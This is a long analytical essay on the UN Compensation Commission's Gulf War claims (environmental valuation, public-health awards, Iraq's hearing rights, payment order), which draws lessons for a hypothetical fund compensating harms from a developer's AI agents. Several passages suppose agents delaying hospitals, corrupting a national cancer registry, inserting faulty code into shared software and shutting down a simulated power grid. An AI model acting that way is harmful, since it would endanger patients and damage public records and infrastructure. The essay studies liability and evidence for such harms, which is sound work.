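The Governing Council of the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) chose to handle claims for the cost of studying the damage first. De Silva (2016), who worked as a lawyer on the UNCC's environmental claims, explains in *Reflections on the United Nations Compensation Commission Experience* that governments used those awards to gather evidence for their later claims. According to the UNCC, the panel's first report dates from June 2001 and its fifth and last from June 2005.

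The panel would pay for a study even if it found no damage, because that result also helped to decide claims. But it refused to pay for purely speculative research. Iran received the full $332,300 it requested to investigate cancer, after early data from two provinces showed a significant rise in cases since 1991. The rise was mainly in leukaemias and lymphomas, which can appear within four or five years of exposure. Most solid tumours take 15 to 20 years, so a study in 2001 would probably have missed them.

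Studies that began ten years after the fires could not make up for missing baseline measurements. The panel's fifth report, published by the UN Compensation Commission, shows how much depended on older records. Iran claimed $217 million for poor harvests in its southern provinces in 1991. It had no ground-level pollution readings, but it did have crop yields for 1986 to 1996, so the panel could estimate the 1991 shortfall. The panel awarded $24 million after allowing for other influences and using the lower prices that farmers received.

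Jordan claimed $126 million for water projects that it said an influx of refugees had made necessary, but it received nothing. It had supplied no investment figures for the years before 1990, and many of the projects were outside the area it said the refugees had affected.

### Separating war damage from other pollution

Iraq pointed out that before the war, tankers, refineries and the earlier Iran-Iraq war had polluted the Gulf, and herds had overgrazed the deserts. The panel paid nothing for damage with an unrelated cause. Where the causes were mixed, it paid for Iraq's share, or nothing if it could not work out that share.

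This was stricter than the UNCC's rule for a ship kept out of port by both the war and the embargo. That rule allowed full compensation because either cause alone would have stopped the ship. Pollution from different sources usually adds up, so it makes sense to charge Iraq only for its part. But refusing any payment when Iraq's share is unknown leaves the claimant with the whole loss whenever data are missing. Kuwait asked for $268 million to clean and monitor its coastal mudflats and received nothing, partly because the panel could not tell how much of the remaining oil came from the invasion.

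### Valuing a damaged shoreline by replacing habitat

Cleaning a beach does not make up for the years when birds could not feed there. Several governments measured that temporary loss by habitat equivalency analysis, which calculates how much extra habitat would make up for it. The analysis counts "services", meaning what a habitat provides for plants and animals, such as food and nesting places:

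loss = sum over all years of (hectares damaged × share of services lost × discount factor)

preserve needed = loss ÷ discounted services gained per hectare of preserve

Suppose an oil spill removes 90 per cent of one hectare's services in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. The loss is 1.8 service hectare-years before discounting, which gives later years less weight.

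Kuwait's shoreline award followed these steps:

1. Kuwait used computer models to estimate that oil had contaminated 4.7 square kilometres of shore, or 470 hectares. The panel accepted this because satellite images, surveys, photographs and witnesses broadly agreed.
2. Kuwait estimated the services lost and the recovery time for each type of shore. The total was 1,402.6 discounted service hectare years, or about three full years for each contaminated hectare.
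3. After comparing six possible projects, Kuwait proposed a nature preserve. It calculated that protecting 140 hectares on Bubiyan Island for 50 years would offset the loss, which implies a gain of about ten discounted years per hectare.
4. The panel agreed that cleaning alone would not make up for the loss. It approved a 140-hectare preserve and paid to run it for 30 years instead of the 20 Kuwait had requested, but with fewer staff and smaller facilities.
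5. The award came to $7.9 million, compared with the $16.6 million Kuwait had claimed. That is about $57,000 per hectare of preserve.

Kuwait used the same models to claim $574 million for lost sea life, which it expressed as 70,000 tonnes of shrimp. The panel rejected this claim because, unlike the other claim, it lacked independent evidence. The panel could not verify the figures for fish stocks before the war, and Kuwait had not produced even informal reports of dead fish.

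### Objections to the habitat method

Iraq argued that international law required compensation only for losses that could be assessed financially, so it should pay to restore a beach but not for the temporary loss of a resource with no market price. *UN Commission Awards Compensation for Environmental and Public Health Damage*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, notes that international bodies had rarely considered the question. The panel rejected Iraq's argument because Resolution 687 covered environmental damage without limiting it to resources with a market price.

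Iraq also called the governments' methods "novel and untried" and pointed out that the international oil-pollution fund refused to pay on the basis of theoretical models. The panel accepted that habitat analysis was fairly new and uncertain, but it relied on the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada over fumes from a smelter. The tribunal in that case had held that an approximate figure was enough if the evidence supported a reasonable inference. The panel would use habitat analysis only for losses that restoration did not cover, and would check the assumptions in each claim.

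Jordan's claim shows why those checks were necessary. Jordan said that refugees had brought up to 1.8 million animals, which overgrazed its rangelands. It calculated that it needed about 25 million hectares of new reserves, although the whole country covers only about 9 million. The panel replaced Jordan's $2.4 billion proposal with a programme to manage grazing, for which it awarded $160 million. The panel reduced the amount partly because Jordan had failed to limit grazing itself.

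Saudi Arabia claimed $5.1 billion for 183 square kilometres of coastal preserves, about $28 million per square kilometre. The panel approved $46 million for 46 square kilometres, about $1 million per square kilometre. It excluded the cost of buying land because Saudi Arabia had not substantiated that cost. The habitat method determines how much land to protect, but it does not stop a claimant from asking too much for that land.

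### What governments claimed for illness and death

Iraq argued that governments could claim for screening people but not for treating them. The panel called it illogical to pay for finding health problems caused by pollution but not for treating them. It also held that a government could claim for injury to its nationals, provided nobody received compensation twice. Governments could not claim for mental pain and anguish, however, because the Governing Council had reserved those claims for individuals.

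The governments had much more difficulty proving their losses. Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia claimed $24.8 billion for public health in the fifth group of claims and received $12 million, or about 5 cents for every $100. These were some of the main claims:

| Claim | Claimed ($ million) | Awarded ($ million) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait: treating mine and ordnance injuries | 2.4 | 2.4 | Records identified 143 patients |
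| Kuwait: treating trauma | 51.6 | 5.9 | A 1993 study showed an increase, but Kuwait overstated it |
| Kuwait: reduced quality of life from trauma | 1,130 | 0 | Unsuitable method of valuation |
| Kuwait: 35 early deaths from smoke | 192.5 | 0 | No evidence of actual deaths |
| Iran: health care for refugees | 5.6 | 3.4 | Care was reasonable, but some costs lacked support |
| Iran: trauma and panic disorder | 2,490 | 0 | No combat in Iran, and weak evidence of a link |
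| Jordan: underweight babies and malnourished children | 211 | 0 | Link through refugees and poverty was too remote |
| Saudi Arabia: heart, lung and other diseases | 13,413 | 0 | Unreliable survey |
| Saudi Arabia: trauma and other psychiatric illness | 900 | 0 | Survey did not link symptoms to wartime events |
| Saudi Arabia: 1,397 early deaths from polluted air | 5,549 | 0 | No evidence of actual deaths |

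Kuwait's claim for treating post-traumatic stress disorder succeeded in part even though it relied on statistics. Researchers had studied the population in 1993, two years after the occupation. Kuwait subtracted the cases it would have expected without a war, then estimated how many patients had sought treatment and how often. The panel accepted the approach but changed the figures:

| | Kuwait's estimate | Panel's estimate |
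|---|---|---|
| Cases caused by the invasion | 90,387 | About 41,700 |
| Treatment visits | 136,597 | 29,615 |
| Cost per visit | $378 | $378 for 12,000 visits to a specialist centre, $78 for the rest |
| Total | $51.6 million | $5.9 million |

Kuwait also claimed $12,500 per case for reduced quality of life. It valued a healthy year at $50,000 and assumed that each person had lost a quarter of one. The panel objected that health planners had designed these measures for choosing between medical programmes, and that Kuwait had not justified applying an American range of values to its own population.

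### Whether the panel was right to reject so much

Rejecting Saudi Arabia's largest health claim was reasonable. Starting in 2003, its researchers interviewed about 20,000 people and asked them to recall illnesses and events from more than a decade earlier. Nobody checked the answers against medical diagnoses. One badly affected town had less than 1 per cent of the exposed area's population but supplied 30 per cent of the sample. For hospital stays, Saudi Arabia relied on patient data from a single hospital in Jeddah, outside the exposed area.

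The studies came late partly because the UNCC made no awards for monitoring until 2001. If it had financed surveys in 1991, Saudi Arabia might have had evidence as good as Kuwait's study of trauma.

The decisions on early deaths are harder to defend. The panel accepted that smoke over Kuwait could have been thick enough to increase mortality, but wanted information about the circumstances of actual deaths. Both governments replied that nobody could identify the victims, because a heart attack caused by smoke looks like any other. If every claimant must identify the victims, a country that causes thousands of deaths through air pollution may never have to pay for them. The panel had accepted approximate evidence for habitats, and could have done the same for deaths.

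However, both governments had only predicted the deaths from estimates of pollution. Kuwait's range was 0 to 116, so its study could not rule out that nobody had died. Death registers could have provided better evidence without identifying anyone. In a region that normally has 30,000 deaths in two years, chance would usually change the total by no more than about 340, so 1,397 extra deaths should be detectable unless something else had also changed. In a country with 2,000 deaths a year, 35 extra deaths could easily be indistinguishable from chance variation.

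### Tying the money to approved projects

The panel specified the places, methods and goals of restoration work as well as the amount of each award. Iraq wanted assurance that governments would spend the money as specified, and in 2005 the Governing Council set up a follow-up programme. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Guidelines for the Follow-up Programme for Environmental Awards* (2005) provided for technical and financial monitoring. Independent reviewers checked the work, and the four governments with restoration awards paid for the programme out of those awards.

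The Governing Council closed the programme in 2013, after deciding that the governments had adequate controls of their own. Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia still had projects to carry out, and promised to follow the plans and report every year. Gaffey records that some projects remained unfinished in February 2022, more than 30 years after the fires, and that the governments were to send future reports to the Security Council.

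Some of the delay came from a lack of money. De Silva says that the 2003 cut in Iraq's contribution held up restoration. By January 2010, however, Iraq had paid enough to cover the environmental awards, so a lack of money cannot explain the following 12 years of delay. The scale of the work may be part of the reason, since some of the projects were larger than anything governments had tried before.

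The delay also weakens one of the panel's decisions. The panel had refused Kuwait's $194 million claim for the temporary loss of desert habitat, partly because it thought Kuwait had overstated how long restoration and recovery would take. It also said that the work should start as soon as possible. Where the work started much later, the loss was greater than the panel had allowed for.

Conditional awards are still sensible for shared resources, because a government could otherwise accept the money without repairing the damage. A future commission should release the money in stages and keep independent reviewers until the repairs are finished.

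### AI harms that no individual can prove

Some deaths in the example case would resemble those from the smoke over Kuwait. If the agents slowed hospitals for three weeks, some patients would die who might have lived, but their families could not prove that the delays were the cause. A country with 300,000 deaths a year would expect about 17,300 in that time, and chance would usually change the number by no more than about 260. If the register showed 18,300 deaths, roughly 1,000 of them would probably be extra deaths.

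If families had proved 400 of those deaths individually, the government could claim for the other 600. At the example's average of $500,000 per death, that would add $300 million to its approved losses. The money should go to health services under an approved plan. The commission should also examine deaths in the following months, because a drop would suggest that some of the victims were already close to death.

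The habitat method could help to value lost public data. Suppose the agents corrupted a national cancer registry that costs $8 million a year to run. While staff rebuilt it from hospital files, doctors and researchers lost 40 per cent of its use in the first year, 25 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. These losses add up to three-quarters of a year's use, so the award could cover the rebuilding and about $6 million of extra work, such as including more hospitals. The method would fail for irreplaceable records, such as the only measurements of a past epidemic.

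Shared software is another example, since many companies and public bodies depend on free programs that volunteers maintain. If agents inserted faulty code into one, each user might lose too little to claim, and the volunteers might have no financial loss. The commission could accept a claim from a government or a software foundation for the cost of finding and removing the code.

### The data to collect beforehand

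| Possible harm | Records needed before the event | Who could collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths and illness | Daily deaths, emergency admissions and cancelled operations by district, for at least five years | Statistical offices and health ministries |
| Psychological harm | Regular health surveys that use the same questions each time | Public-health institutes |
| Damage to public data | Dated copies stored offline, with digital fingerprints that reveal changes | National archives and the agencies that own the data |
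| Damage to power or communications | Normal failure rates and repair times | Network operators and their regulators |
| Damage to shared software | Earlier versions and a list of major users | Software foundations and cybersecurity agencies |
| Any of these | Which AI systems each organization used, where and when | The organizations, with regular reports to a regulator |

The last row matters most, because without it a commission could tell that deaths had risen, but not whether they had risen more where the agents were running. Hospitals that did not use the agents would provide a comparison only if they had similar patients. An independent body should keep copies of the records, since the developer could gain from understating the harm and the governments from exaggerating it.

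Many countries already collect some of this information, but poorer ones may have incomplete death registers. An AI fund could pay to improve these registers before any disaster and finance studies within weeks of one. Spending $1 million on early studies in each of the 60 countries would cost $60 million, or 0.12 per cent of the developer's $50 billion.

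## Giving the respondent a hearing

Iraq's lawyers and scientists could contest the later environmental claims before the United Nations Compensation Commission in writing and at hearings. Iraq could do neither for nearly all of the commission's other claims, although its oil revenue paid for the awards.

### What Iraq could and could not do

In May 1991 the UN Secretary-General proposed telling Iraq about every claim and letting it comment. The Security Council did not adopt that part of the plan and left the rules to the UNCC's Governing Council, which took about a year to agree on them. de Silva (2014), in *International Conflict Related Environmental Claims*, argues that disagreement over Iraq's role was probably one reason the Security Council delegated the question. The United States had seen individual claims stall for years at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and did not want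 to give Iraq similar chances to delay claims.

The rules of June 1992 gave Iraq much less than the Secretary-General had proposed, though its rights in the environmental claims later grew.

| | Urgent claims (A to C) | Larger claims (D to F) | Later environmental claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on quarterly summary reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See claim files | Selected samples | If the panel agreed | Yes |
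| Submit a written defence | No | If the panel asked for one | Yes |
| Argue at a hearing | No | If the panel invited it | Yes |
| Appeal | No | No | No |

The quarterly reports listed the number of claims, the total each country sought and the main legal and factual issues. Iraq could therefore argue that a type of loss should not count, but not that a particular claimant had left Kuwait a year before the invasion. The category C panel recorded in 1996 that it had taken Iraq's comments into account. The panel made an exception among the urgent claims for the Egyptian workers' transfers, which it let Iraq check against its own records.

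In categories D to F, a panel could show Iraq the file if a claim was "unusually large or complex", particularly if Iraq had been a party to the contract in dispute. Few panels did so in the early years, according to de Silva. Iraqi delegates could also address the Governing Council and circulate papers, but they had no vote. The Council could change a recommended award or send it back to the panel, though Gaffey records that it never sent one back.

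### The well-fire claim

In July 1993 the Kuwait Oil Company claimed $951.6 million for putting out the fires at its wells, sealing them and making them safe. It said Iraqi forces had blown up 798 of its 914 working wells, and that 603 were burning when the troops withdrew. The panel classified the claim as unusually large or complex, sent the company detailed questions and asked Iraq for a written response. Iraq replied that Allied bombing had caused the fires, and it disputed the company's documents, witnesses and figures.

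The panel scheduled a four-day hearing in Geneva from 29 July 1996. The United Nations' *Panel Appointed by Compensation Commission's Governing Council* (1996) reports that on 27 July the Governing Council received Iraq's request for money from the Compensation Fund to hire lawyers and experts, which Iraq said it could not afford because of the trade embargo. Iraq asked the panel to postpone the hearing until the Council answered, but the Council had ended its session four days earlier and would not meet again until October.

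On 31 July the panel refused. It said that it had no power to grant the request and that even a short delay would make it miss its deadline. Iraq's delegates, who had been attending as "observers under protest", then left, and the hearing finished without them the next day.

Both sides could have handled this better. The commission had announced the dates in May, so Iraq could have asked for money much earlier. But the panel's deadline was not until late November, and the Governing Council could have extended it by six months. Waiting until October would have done little harm, since Iraq had not yet begun selling oil under UN rules and the fund had hardly any money to pay such a large award.

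The panel recommended $610.0 million. That looks like a cut of more than a third, but the details in UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations* (1996) give a different picture:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Original claim | 951.6 |
| Reduction the company made after the hearing | 0.9 |
| Costs the panel rejected | 3.1 |
| Costs the panel moved to the company's other claims | 337.6 |
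| Award | 610.0 |

Most of the costs that the panel moved were for equipment that the company kept using to rebuild its oil fields. The panel could not verify that later use in this claim, so it left those costs for another panel. It approved 99.5 per cent of the $613 million that it did decide.

Iraq's main defence would probably have failed even with better lawyers. The panel found that Iraqi explosives had caused most of the fires, and the Governing Council's rules made Iraq liable for military operations by either side anyway. Accountants might have helped Iraq more, because the company's claim included $146 million for project management and $121 million for support facilities, and the panel had to estimate how much of such costs belonged to the firefighting. It sent a team to Kuwait for six days to examine invoices and accounts that the company had not submitted to the commission, so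 Iraq could not have found mistakes in them by reading the claim file.

### Critics of the procedure

Schneider, one of Iraq's lawyers, questioned the procedure in a 1998 article, *How Fair and Efficient is the United Nations Compensation Commission System*. De Silva includes Schneider among several critics who considered the restrictions on Iraq victor's justice. Others compared Iraq's treatment with Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles. Cusato, writing about the environmental claims, questions the commission's "punitive/biased nature".

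Their case rests on several features of the system that made one another worse. The Security Council had already decided that Iraq was liable, so Iraq could contest only the amounts, and it could rarely see the evidence for them. The final decisions were made by a Governing Council on which the United States, Britain and France, Iraq's recent enemies, had permanent seats. Companies from those countries were also among the claimants. Iraqi money ultimately paid for the commission's lawyers, accountants and loss adjusters, but Iraq could not use that money to hire its own.

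Chung (2005) treats the problem more as one of balancing Iraq's rights against those of more than 2.67 million individual claimants who needed a workable process.

Defenders of the commission reply that Iraq had accepted liability. That is a good answer to the complaint that the panels never asked whether Iraq was responsible for the invasion, but it does not justify keeping Iraq from checking whether a company had really lost $50 million.

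They also point out that if Iraq had contested just one in ten claims, the panels would have had about 269,000 disputes to settle, and people who had lost their jobs and homes would have waited years longer. De Silva adds that the restrictions may have protected individuals from Iraqi retaliation. These are strong reasons against arguing every small claim separately or giving Iraq the claimants' names. But a few statisticians could have tested the commission's samples and valuation formulas without delaying individual claims, and staff could have removed names from any files the statisticians needed.

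### Whether low awards protected Iraq

Another reply is that the panels themselves protected Iraq, since they awarded only about 15 per cent of the money claimed. *Dispute System Design* (McGovern 2009) gives figures for each category of claim, which differ slightly from those in the commission's final report.

| Category | Claimed ($ billion) | Awarded ($ billion) | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
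| A | 3.5 | 3.2 | 91% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% |
| C | 11.5 | 5.2 | 45% |
| D | 16.5 | 3.3 | 20% |
| E, including export guarantees | 84.9 | 26.6 | 31% |
| F | 236.1 | 14.0 | 6% |

Governments' claims in category F made up two-thirds of the money claimed, so they lower the overall award rate. Everyone else received about a third of what they asked for. Claimants in category A could ask only for fixed sums and could not inflate their claims, so the high rate in that category does not prove that the panel was lenient.

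A commission can also overpay a claimant while awarding a low percentage of the claim. Suppose a company lost $1 million, claimed $8 million and received $1.2 million. The commission would have awarded 15 per cent of the claim and still paid a fifth too much. Some governments did ask for extravagant sums, including Jordan for its nature reserves. Rejecting such a claim shows that a panel was paying attention, but it is little evidence that the panel's actual awards were accurate. The UN's internal auditors thought that the commission had significantly overpaid claimants.

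The figures also cannot show whether a stronger defence would have reduced the awards. The lowest rate, about 0.5 per cent, was for the final group of environmental claims, for which Iraq had expert help, but those claims were also the hardest to prove.

McGovern, who advised the commission on processing individual claims, concludes that Iraq's limited role probably did not change the total it paid but did affect particular awards. The total mattered most for Iraq, but errors in particular awards would matter more in the example case, where the fund is fixed.

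### The reforms of 2000

Iraq won better procedures partly because of a dispute over a single claim. The Kuwait Petroleum Corporation had asked for $21.6 billion for lost oil and gas sales. In June 2000 the Governing Council received a panel's recommendation to award $15.9 billion, and Russia and France objected. Al Bawaba's *Dispute Arises at UN on Iraqi Debt for Oil Losses by Kuwaitis* (2000) relayed a New York Times report that this was the first time a dispute had blocked the commission's work.

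The Security Council's members reached a compromise in late September. According to MEES's *Security Council Endorses KPC Claims Against Iraq* (2000), they endorsed the full $15.9 billion and reduced Iraq's payments into the fund. They also agreed that the commission should review its procedures by the end of the year. The Governing Council approved the results of the review on 7 December.

The reforms made hearings compulsory for the environmental claims and gave Iraq money from the Compensation Fund to hire international experts to contest them. The Governing Council approved the arrangements for this assistance in June 2001. But the commission had awarded over $32 billion by the time of the reforms (UN Compensation Commission, *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Approves Awards*, 2000). That was about three-fifths of the eventual total, and the oil company's award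 alone made up 30 per cent of that total.

The money came too late for the first two of the five groups of environmental claims. According to de Silva, Iraq's arguments improved markedly from the third group onwards. The panel upheld some of Iraq's objections when governments tried to increase their claims after filing them. Iraq's scientists also found weaknesses that the panel's own experts had noticed, and some awards fell as a result. De Silva had some reason to think well of a larger Iraqi role, having been on the legal staff that pushed for it, but these are specific effects on the outcome. Iraq still had no right to inspect the damaged sites, which were in neighbouring countries.

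Politics also helped, because France and Russia wanted to resume trade with Iraq, and after the 2003 invasion the United States and Britain wanted its new government to succeed. A respondent should not have to wait for a proper hearing until its opponents change their minds about it.

### Why a company could resist payment

Iraq could not appeal the Governing Council's decisions to any court. An AI developer would have more options, because a commission would need national courts or governments to seize the developer's assets. Many constitutions protect companies' property and their right to a fair hearing, as does the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with 46 member countries.

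A decision by the Security Council would not necessarily remove those rights. In 2001 a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody had shown him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him because the EU had violated his rights to property, a hearing and review by a court. The EU relisted him after giving him a summary of the reasons. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again because the EU had not substantiated the allegations.

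A Swiss case is even closer to compensation. The same 2003 resolution that cut Iraq's payments to 5 per cent also required countries to freeze assets linked to Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. Switzerland moved to confiscate the assets of Montana Management, a company registered in Panama, and of its Iraqi managing director. The Swiss courts refused to examine whether the two belonged on the UN's sanctions list. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated their right to a fair hearing, because the courts should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary.

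These rulings would not let a developer reopen every claim. The Strasbourg court required only protection against arbitrary decisions. A developer that had argued its case before independent arbitrators would find it hard to show that it had received no hearing, especially if it had agreed to the commission in a settlement.

American courts could be a bigger obstacle if the developer's main assets were in the United States. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida refused to enforce a $97 million Nicaraguan judgment against Dole and Dow for 150 people who said a pesticide had made them sterile. Under a special Nicaraguan law, once claimants proved that they had been exposed and were sterile, the court presumed that the pesticide was the cause, and the companies could not rebut that presumption. The judge held, among other things, that this denied the companies due process, and an appeals court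 upheld the decision in 2011. A commission that relied heavily on presumptions would therefore have to let the developer rebut them.

An unfair procedure could greatly reduce what victims receive. If the developer's home courts refused to enforce the awards because of it, and other countries could reach only a fifth of the developer's $50 billion, claimants in the example case would receive 5 cents on the dollar instead of 25.

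### A minimum hearing for the developer

The developer should have at least these rights:

1. It can contest the common questions before the bench of arbitrators, and see the hospital, bank and power-grid records on which the harmed countries rely.
2. Its statisticians receive the sampling plan, the valuation formulas and the test results before the commission applies them to everyone.
3. Its experts can examine a random sample of small claims without claimants' names, and the full files of large claims under a duty of confidentiality.
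4. It can ask arbitrators who did not decide the claim to review any award above a set amount for legal mistakes and clear factual errors. Claimants have the same right.

Testing a sample of claims can quickly settle a dispute over a large sum. Suppose the commission finds that 6 per cent of small claims are invalid, but the developer's experts check 1,000 random files and find 9 per cent. If the true rate were 6 per cent, a sample of that size would usually show between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, so one team is probably making mistakes or using a different standard. The difference amounts to 300,000 claims, worth $900 million at $3,000 each. The bench could resolve the disagreement by examining the few dozen files on which the two teams differ.

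Removing names would not make those files anonymous, because the developer could use its own logs to identify a user from the time and place of a cancelled payment. Outside experts should therefore examine the files on the commission's computers, without being allowed to copy them or combine them with the developer's data.

Reviews of large awards would be manageable. In the example case, 60 reviews of government awards would cover $50 billion of approved losses. The commission should pay the undisputed part of an award during a review, and set a deadline of perhaps six months for the review so that neither side gains from delay.

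Iraq's experience at the well-fire hearing suggests setting aside money for the defence from the start. A developer whose assets the courts have frozen may be unable to pay its lawyers. A $50 million defence budget would be 0.1 per cent of the fund.

But a developer that pays $50 billion regardless of what the commission awards may not bother to use these rights. Gordon (2016), in *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions*, summarises the legal scholar Devika Hovell's argument that the reasons for due process depend on the function it serves in each setting. Here a hearing has to protect the other claimants as well as the developer. The commission should appoint an independent advocate for the fund, with the same access to files and right to request reviews as the developer.

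### Trade secrets and evidence

Iraq struggled to get access to the claimants' evidence. In an AI case, the harmed countries would be the ones struggling for access, because they would need the developer's records and the developer would want to keep many of them secret.

Some secrecy would be legitimate, because competitors could copy the developer's training methods and criminals could use details of its security to attack the agents again. American courts handle a similar problem in patent cases by letting outside lawyers and experts read a company's source code on a computer with no internet connection, under orders not to share it. The bench could do the same and publish a summary of anything that affected its decision. The developer should not be able to rely on a document in its defence if it refuses to show it even to independent experts.

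Logs may record what an agent did but not why. Experts for the harmed countries should therefore be able to run the same version of the model, with the same settings and instructions, to see whether it fails again. Because an AI model can respond differently to identical instructions, one run without a failure would not clear the developer. If the agent shut down a simulated power grid in 50 of 1,000 runs, the bench would have good evidence that the failure could happen without an outside attacker.

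The developer might object that a simulation leaves out conditions that mattered during the failure, such as a customer's faulty software. The developer should be free to add those conditions and repeat the test in front of the other side's experts. To make these tests possible, the developer must preserve the model as it was during the failure, including any connected safety filters and software, before its engineers begin repairs.

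## Paying claimants when the fund falls short

A commission that has approved more than it can pay must decide who gets money first and whether some claimants must accept less. The UN Secretary-General predicted in the *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (1991) that approved claims at the UNCC would far exceed the fund's resources at any given time. He left the Governing Council to choose between paying claims in full and paying a percentage, with any unpaid part remaining a debt.

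### How the UNCC staged its payments

The UNCC Governing Council's *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanism* (March 1994) put individuals in categories A to C first in the order of payment. It required equal treatment for similar claimants within a category, regardless of when the panels decided their claims. Each successful claimant in those categories would initially receive $2,500, or the whole award if it was smaller.

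The United Nations' *Letter Dated 28 April 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994) warned that the commission's fund had enough for about $4 million of awards due in May, but nothing for more than $200 million due in the autumn. The commission still paid category B claims, for deaths and serious injuries, in full by the end of 1996. Wooldridge and Elias explain that this took a large part of its own budget, and that it nearly ran out of operating money later that year. Most other claimants had to wait for Iraq's oil exports to resume.

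| Period | Most that each claimant could receive | Total paid | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 1999 | $2,500 (categories A to C only) | $3.25 billion | 1.5 million |
| 1999 to September 2000 | $25,000, then another $75,000 | About $5 billion | Almost 900,000 |
| From October 2000 | $5 million, then $10 million a round (categories D to F) | Over $9 billion | About 8,000 |
| 2003 to January 2022 | $100,000 a round, rising to $2 million in 2005 and $10 million in 2009 | About $35 billion | Mostly large companies and governments |

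The last total is the final figure in Gaffey minus the earlier phases. Because everyone in a round had the same limit, the commission finished paying small awards long before large ones. The UNCC's *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (1999) also let it pay off any remaining balance of $1,000 or less, so it didn't have to send another tiny payment. From October 2000, newly approved claims received their first $5 million before older ones received any more, so companies lost less by having their claims decided late.

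When the Security Council cut Iraq's contribution in 2003, the commission limited total payments to $200 million a quarter. It lifted that limit in September 2005. By December only 85 claims still had unpaid balances, but those balances totaled $32.4 billion, according to the UNCC's *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Has Concluded Its Fifty-Eighth Session* (2005). The last payment, $629.3 million in January 2022, went to Kuwait for its state oil company.

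### What a large award lost without interest

The UNCC's Governing Council promised in *Awards of Interest* (1992) to pay interest from the date of the loss, after it had paid the awards. In March 2005 it decided to pay no interest. Gaffey attributes the decision largely to a lack of funds and to the time and resources needed to pay interest to every claimant. At 3 per cent, interest on the $32.4 billion would have cost nearly $1 billion in the first year, almost half of what Iraq later paid each year.

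The Council also refused to reimburse the cost of preparing claims. It ruled this out for category C claims in 1991. For the larger claims, it discussed the question for 13 years before dropping it in June 2005, again partly for lack of money. Companies that had hired accountants in the meantime had to pay them out of their awards.

The Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's award shows how much value a long wait can destroy. The UNCC later put the award at $14.7 billion, rather than the $15.9 billion reported in 2000. The unpaid balance was still $10.1 billion in July 2013 (UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations*). It fell to $4.6 billion in October 2014 (UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out US$1.06 Billion* (2014)) and $1.7 billion in April 2021 (UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out $380 Million* (2021)). Dividing each payment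 by 1.03 for every year since 2000 gives its value in that year:

| Payments made | Average date assumed | Amount ($ billion) | Value in 2000 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2013 | 2010 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| July 2013 to October 2014 | Early 2014 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| October 2014 to April 2021 | 2019 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| April 2021 to January 2022 | Late 2021 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 14.7 | 9.7 |

The award therefore lost about a third of its value, and at an interest rate of 5 per cent it would have lost half. The date in the first row is a guess, but moving it to 2005 would raise the total only to about $10.2 billion. By comparison, a worker's $2,500 award for a loss in August 1990, paid in August 1997, lost less than a fifth of its value at 3 per cent.

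### The September 11th fund's shortfall

The reopened VCF ran short because nobody knew how many people would fall ill. Congress reopened it in 2011, mainly for people made sick by dust and toxins, and by 2015 had provided $7.375 billion for claims filed up to December 2020. *Statement of Rupa Bhattacharyya* (Bhattacharyya, 2019), the special master's testimony to Congress, reports that in February 2018 the fund expected to spend $7.295 billion, just within its limit. A year later it expected to need $11.991 billion.

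Claims for people who had died rose from 610 at the end of 2015 to 2,252 by May 2019. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted between 2,500 and 10,000 cancer awards if the fund ran until 2025, and the fund had already made 7,750. Many more people who had lived, worked or studied near the site were also filing claims. For years, many of them had thought the fund was only for rescue workers.

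From 25 February 2019, Bhattacharyya cut awards by 50 per cent for claims submitted by 1 February and by 70 per cent for later ones. People who had already received their awards kept them in full. If the total had been known from the beginning, the fund could have paid everyone about 61 per cent of their award.

The cuts were even deeper for people with other benefits, because the law required the fund to subtract those benefits in full from the reduced award. Suppose a cancer patient had a calculated award of $250,000 and $60,000 in disability payments. Before the cuts, the patient would have received $190,000. A 70 per cent cut would reduce the award to $75,000, and the patient would receive $15,000 after the fund subtracted the benefits.

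Bhattacharyya considered reducing only the largest awards, but that would have hurt people too ill to work. Paying in full until the money ran out would have left later claimants with nothing. A percentage cut was the fairest of these options, and most people who answered the fund's public consultation supported it. Bhattacharyya still told reporters, "I am painfully aware of the inequity of the situation", according to GBH's *9/11 Victims Compensation Fund Cuts Payouts By As Much As 70 Percent* (2019).

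WHYY's *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* reported that New York's representatives in Congress called the cuts devastating and promised to reverse them. Luis Alvarez, a retired police detective with cancer, testified for a permanent fund in June 2019 and died less than three weeks later. The law named after him took effect on 29 July. It lets people claim until October 2090. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law sets no limit on total benefits. The fund then paid the affected claimants the rest of their awards.

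According to VCF (2026) statistics, the reopened fund had made initial decisions on 77,302 of 112,302 claims by 31 August 2026 and had awarded $18.56 billion. Those awards were two and a half times the amount Congress had provided by 2015. Taxpayers could cover the difference, but a fund that depends on one company's payments cannot draw on them.

### Three payment rules for the example case

Iraq eventually paid every award in full, so the order of payment at the UNCC affected only how long claimants waited. In the example case, the developer's money runs out at $50 billion, and claimants too far back in the queue will never be paid. If a commission copied the UNCC's equal rounds and every loss matched the average for its type, small claimants would receive their full $3,000. Each bereaved family, business and government would get about $167,000, which for a government would cover about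 0.02% of its $833 million loss.

Three other rules are possible:

- **Pro rata:** every claimant receives the same percentage.
- **Individuals first:** small claimants and bereaved families receive everything before businesses and governments receive anything.
- **First payment:** every individual receives $1,500, and the remaining money covers an equal percentage of everyone's unpaid balance.

The table gives the payment from the developer's initial $20 billion, followed by the total after ten years.

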